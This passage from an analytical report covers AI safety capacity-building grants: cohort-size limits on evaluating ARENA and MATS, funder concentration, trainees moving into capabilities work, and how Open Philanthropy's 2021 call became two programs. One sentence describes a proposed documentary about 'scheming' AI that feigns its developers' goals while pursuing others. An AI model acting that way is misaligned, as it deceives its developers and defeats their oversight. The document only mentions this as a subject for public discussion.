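Small cohorts are a serious obstacle. Even in a simple comparison of *n* participants with *n* rejected applicants, where about half would enter the field anyway, the smallest effect that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

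2.8 × √(0.5/*n*)

The smallest effect detectable with one ARENA cohort of about 30 people is 36 percentage points. With 300 people in each group, it falls to 11 points, and a true discontinuity design would need even more people. Thomas-Walters therefore recommended pooling data from several programs.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that a study of people near the cutoff would miss the strongest participants. The commenter thought the best three people in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Both points seem right. The proposed study would be more useful for deciding whether to expand a program than for deciding whether it should exist.

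Another reader suggested choosing randomly among good applicants. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and that there may be little time before very powerful AI arrives. These are reasonable objections to an experiment, but neither is much reason to avoid studying past applicants. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

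### One funder and one movement

The funder may have evidence that it has not published. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS without publishing them, and expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. It could well judge this work better than an outside evaluator, but other donors and applicants cannot check its reasoning. Another commenter wished that it would at least publish its analyses of grants above $10 million.

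This matters more because so much of the field depends on Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. In 2026 it committed $50 million to Kairos for two years, and Kairos thanked Bergal and her team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. An informed funder's advice can be valuable, but a few grantmakers' mistaken view could spread through many programs at once.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programs tended to publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which had never received a major funder's grant, was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd called this a selection effect, since programs that struggle to raise money have more reason to commission an assessment. He is probably right, but this also implies that programs have little incentive to show their results to anyone else once a large funder is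 confident in them.

Ties to effective altruism also make the evidence harder to interpret. Of the nine people whose career histories Bergal published, two worked at Coefficient Giving, and Floyd and Kidd worked at organizations it funded. Bergal was open about this selection, and people in the field know a lot about how they entered it. But this group, like the 2020 survey's respondents, is unlikely to include anyone put off by effective altruism, and it may also miss people who entered AI safety by a completely different route.

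Bergal wrote that capacity building can do harm, for example by alienating potential supporters, misrepresenting important ideas, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She counted Bankman-Fried's actions as a substantial harm, but still judged the overall effect to be very positive. She gave no calculation and said her post was not meant to answer the contrary arguments. She also thought that more people had been encountering AI safety directly since 2023, which partly answers the concern about EA.

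A reader of Bergal's post described meeting dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI regardless of their experience or interests. Another commenter replied that the field needed managers, recruiters and communicators as well as researchers, and gave the example of two doctors who had become exceptional contributors. Their example shows that such a career change can work, but not whether the doctors would have done more good in public health.

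### Trainees who advance AI capabilities

The skills that ARENA and MATS teach are also useful for making AI more powerful. MATS identified three alumni from its early programs who described their current work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, or roughly 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Some of those jobs may not involve capabilities, and other alumni may work on capabilities elsewhere.

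Defenders of these programs point out that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. One reader of Kairos's announcement, who ran a university group, argued that training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would still be worthwhile. The person who had raised the concern was unconvinced and asked what would happen if AI progress involved nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

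Suppose there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a program adds 50 to each group. If progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner. But the number of safety researchers grows by 50%, so the total safety research done before it arrives rises by about 42%. On these assumptions the program helps, even with a much worse record than Clay's estimate implies.

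But if safety depends mainly on things that take calendar time, such as passing laws or negotiating an international agreement, extra researchers may do little to make up for the lost 5%. Safety research can also speed up AI development directly, which a count of alumni in capabilities jobs would not measure. The critic was more comfortable with training people for policy and other nontechnical work, and wanted technical programs to encourage alumni to leave jobs where they were making matters worse.

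## How the call was replaced by an AI program and a broader one

In August 2024 Rose and Bergal replaced the call with two funding programs. One funds efforts to build capacity for reducing risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. The other funds programs and events on catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics.

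Open Philanthropy's announcement of the AI program appeared on LessWrong on August 14, 2024. The date of the broader program's announcement is less certain, but each announcement mentions the other program, so Rose and Bergal probably published them at about the same time. In both, they wrote that the new programs had replaced the 2021 request for proposals. The call was by then using the version reworded around catastrophic risks, so that version ended too, probably about a year after the team made the revision.

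### The AI program

Rose and Bergal wanted to help new people start work on risks from transformative AI, including people from outside computer science. They also wanted to support those already in the field, for example through events where people could build professional networks, and to contribute to public discussion of transformative AI and its possible effects, good and bad. The last aim goes beyond recruitment, since a documentary can improve public understanding without changing anyone's career. They therefore described capacity building as "building society's capacity" to navigate these risks.

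The first category of work was training and mentorship. The team had already funded BlueDot, MATS and ML4Good, and it was open to more programs in technical alignment. But Rose and Bergal thought other fields might be relatively neglected, such as compute governance (control over the chips and data centers used to develop AI) and information security at the companies building the most advanced models. For example, an applicant might offer an online course to software engineers who wanted to move into information security.

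The team had not funded many events of the kind it now wanted to support. It was especially interested in events that would introduce newcomers to experienced professionals, reach a new audience or bring together people who disagreed. Rose and Bergal suggested a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, and a conference where people working on AI safety could meet people working on AI ethics. The team would also fund regular meetups for people who shared a city, profession or interest, such as a weekly group for mid-career professionals in London.

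Student groups had to apply through a separate program. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving still directed them to a separate page, although it had closed that program the previous summer.

Bergal and Zabel had preferred media projects that promoted existing work, but Rose and Bergal were equally interested in new material and in better presentations of familiar subjects. One of their hypothetical projects was a documentary series about "scheming" AI, meaning AI that would pretend to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. They wanted the series to include thoughtful cases for and against this possibility. The program was also open to almost any other project that would build capacity, including discussion platforms, career advice and shared offices.

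The program mostly did not fund research. The team was unlikely to give an academic lab general research funding, but it might pay for a fellowship or workshop there. Rose and Bergal acknowledged that the distinction could be unclear and encouraged people to apply if they were unsure. If a project also fit another team's call, they preferred that the applicant use that call.

### The broader program

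Under the broader program, Open Philanthropy would consider funding scholarships, fellowships, internships, courses, conferences, retreats and similar activities for people at any career stage. The subjects included effective altruism, catastrophic risks, biosecurity, forecasting and "AI for epistemics", which means using AI to help people reason and work out what is true. Academics developing university courses were to apply for the separate course grants.

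Rose and Bergal's examples of past grants included Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students interested in existential risk; the Research Scholars Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Effective Altruism Global, a series of conferences. The team had removed "effective altruism" from its own name in 2023 but still used the phrase in the title of a program.

Applicants with AI projects were supposed to choose the AI program, but Rose and Bergal wrote that the choice was unlikely to affect the outcome. The same team ran both programs, so the split was probably meant more to make them clear to different applicants than to judge those applicants by different standards.

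### Old and new terms

| Term | 2021 call | AI program | Broader program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mainly gifted people aged 15 to 25, and large audiences for media | New and experienced people from any relevant field, and audiences for media | People at any career stage |
| Subject | Effective altruism, rationality, longtermism, catastrophic risks | Risks from transformative AI | Catastrophic risks, effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and others |
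| Kinds of project | Programs for young people; spreading good material | Training, events, groups, media and most other capacity building | Programs and events |
| Form of application | Pre-proposal of under 750 words, then more information on invitation | One form, then any follow-up questions | One form, then any follow-up questions |
| Time to decision | Reply within two months | Eight weeks for most decisions, later three months | Eight weeks for most decisions, later three months |

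Rose and Bergal explained only a few of these changes. They justified the focus on AI by saying that transformative AI might arrive in the coming decades and that it was unclear whether the results would be good or bad. They gave no reason for splitting the call, removing the age range or dropping the pre-proposal.

One likely reason for the change is that the old terms had fallen behind what the team was doing. Rose had already said in 2022 that a project for mid-career workers could qualify. A separate AI program also fits Zabel's argument that many people doing outreach cared mainly about AI and should say so. An engineer worried about AI could now apply without wondering whether the team expected an interest in effective altruism.

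The team still seemed confident in young people after it widened the age range. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal wrote that university groups and workshops for promising young people were still extremely neglected relative to their past impact. But the AI program's hypothetical training projects and events all seem to be for university students or adults, so it looks less like a program for teenagers than the old call did.

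The two new programs did not quite cover everything the old call had. The broader one was for programs and events, so a podcast about pandemics or a magazine about effective altruism would fit neither. *Asterisk* and the translation projects in Brazil and Japan, all funded through the old call, would probably not have fit either. Rose and Bergal told applicants with such projects to use the team's general application, though a magazine editor would be less likely to discover it than a call that explicitly asked for magazines.

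### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas

Neither new program mentioned rationality, one of the old call's subjects. Rose and Bergal did not say why, but the timing suggests it may have been because Good Ventures was going to stop funding several areas. Berger (2024) shared the foundation's statement about this, *An update from Good Ventures*, on June 14, 2024, two months before the AI program appeared.

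Good Ventures said the areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that it was not leaving any whole program. It had expanded quickly and found that it had taken on more subjects than it could handle. The foundation had made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

The statement did not list the areas. Commenters on Berger's post named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy apparently could no longer fund Lightcone. He thought the policy was closer to blacklisting a community than to simply reducing the number of priorities.

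Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to deal with the problem "with a scalpel", but that he could not judge well enough, when making a grant, how it would turn out. He could not know every grantee and still felt responsible for all of them, so he needed a broader rule. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if supporting it seemed likely to do more good than harm. He denied that reputation was his only concern. Each area also took energy and attention, which he considered scarcer than money, and he hoped other donors would take over the areas he was leaving.

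The withdrawal probably affected the capacity-building team. The team had supported rationality projects, and its 2023 survey suggested that they mattered. Among respondents, 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped start LessWrong, as one of the four main influences on their careers, and 5% named Lightcone. Only university groups, 80,000 Hours and effective altruism conferences ranked above Yudkowsky.

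The amount of money was probably small. If Good Ventures counted the team's work as a single focus area, the cuts were less than a tenth of it. Neither Rose nor Bergal seems to have publicly linked the withdrawal to the new programs, so the withdrawal is only a plausible explanation for the missing word. A rationality workshop could also still have qualified, at least formally, under the broader program's "other areas".

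Good Ventures later relaxed some of its restrictions, and by October 2025 it was willing to support work on digital minds again and to consider a few other subjects case by case. In 2026 Habryka announced a new grantmaking program, Lightcone Commons. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Moskovitz among the program's initial funders, so he had evidently not ruled out all further cooperation with Lightcone.

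### Calls run by other teams

Open Philanthropy had separate calls for direct work on AI. Its governance team opened one in July 2024, a month before Rose and Bergal announced theirs. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

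Applicants began with an expression of interest, which the team suggested should take no more than an hour. The team aimed to answer within three weeks and typically asked successful applicants for a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. It also published its main considerations, including the project's plan for reducing risk, the applicant's record and judgment, the ways the project could fail, and its cost. Applicants to the outreach call had received considerably less guidance. The governance team usually preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

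The governance call and the capacity-building program could both fund fellowships, mentorship and courses. Under Rose and Bergal's rule, the organizer of a governance fellowship would normally have applied to the governance team. Coefficient Giving closed the governance call on January 25, 2026, so organizers of new governance fellowships would now presumably apply to the capacity-building team, which has included governance among its fields from the start.

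Coefficient Giving closed the governance call so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps. In 2022 Zabel had favored open calls partly because they could bring in good projects for relatively little staff time. She may have been right about her own team, but the governance team's decision shows that even a popular call can take too much staff time if staff could find better grants by searching.

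The technical AI safety team opened a call in February 2025 for research in 21 areas, with about $40 million available, according to Longterm Wiki. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the call had helped the team more than triple its annual giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. He did not separate the grants made through the call from the rest, so the call's share of the increase is unclear. But the team had concluded that progress now depended mainly on money and talent, because better AI models had made experimental safety research easier. It also simplified its approval process for the call to move faster.

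### The programs under Coefficient Giving

In its November 18 press release about its name change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had gone from advising mainly one philanthropic partner to advising several major donors. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving now organizes its grants into funds, and the capacity-building team's two programs are in different funds. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a grant directory, lists the AI program under Navigating Transformative AI and the broader program, along with career development funding, under Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities.

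Rose is listed as the program director for this second fund. Coefficient Giving describes it in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* as supporting work on catastrophic risks that falls outside the AI and biosecurity funds, including research fellowships and support for the effective altruism movement. The fund has made more than 250 grants, totaling more than $400 million. The capacity-building team had already counted over 1,080 grants by spring 2024, so the two totals must cover different sets of grants.

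The team had four staff in 2021. Bergal wrote in March 2026 that it had 11, a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for AI grantmaking, and had given away over $150 million in 2025. That is roughly $14 million per person, compared with about $15 million per person in 2021, so hiring has only about kept pace with spending.

This may help explain why applicants now wait longer. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy still expected to make most decisions on the AI program within eight weeks. By February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics* gave an estimate of three months for the broader program, and by August the AI program had the same estimate. Coefficient Giving did not explain the change. It may have received more applications, or the new estimate may be more realistic about how long decisions had always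 taken.

Both programs have outlasted the governance call. The AI program was accepting applications "until further notice" in August 2026. In May, a listing on the effective altruism website still described the broader program as open. By early December, Coefficient Giving had apparently not announced the closure of either program.

It is harder to say how much money is available. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 estimate relies on only 226 published grants, but the technical team alone reported more than 200, so the list is probably missing many. In March, Berger was more cautious about 2026. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically, because some teams would focus on starting organizations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

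Coefficient Giving has since begun searching more directly for people to start those organizations. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reported that most of the activities Coefficient Giving would like to see had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. Information security was one example, and Rose and Bergal had already suggested in 2024 that this field was neglected. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to take on specific unsolved problems in AI safety.
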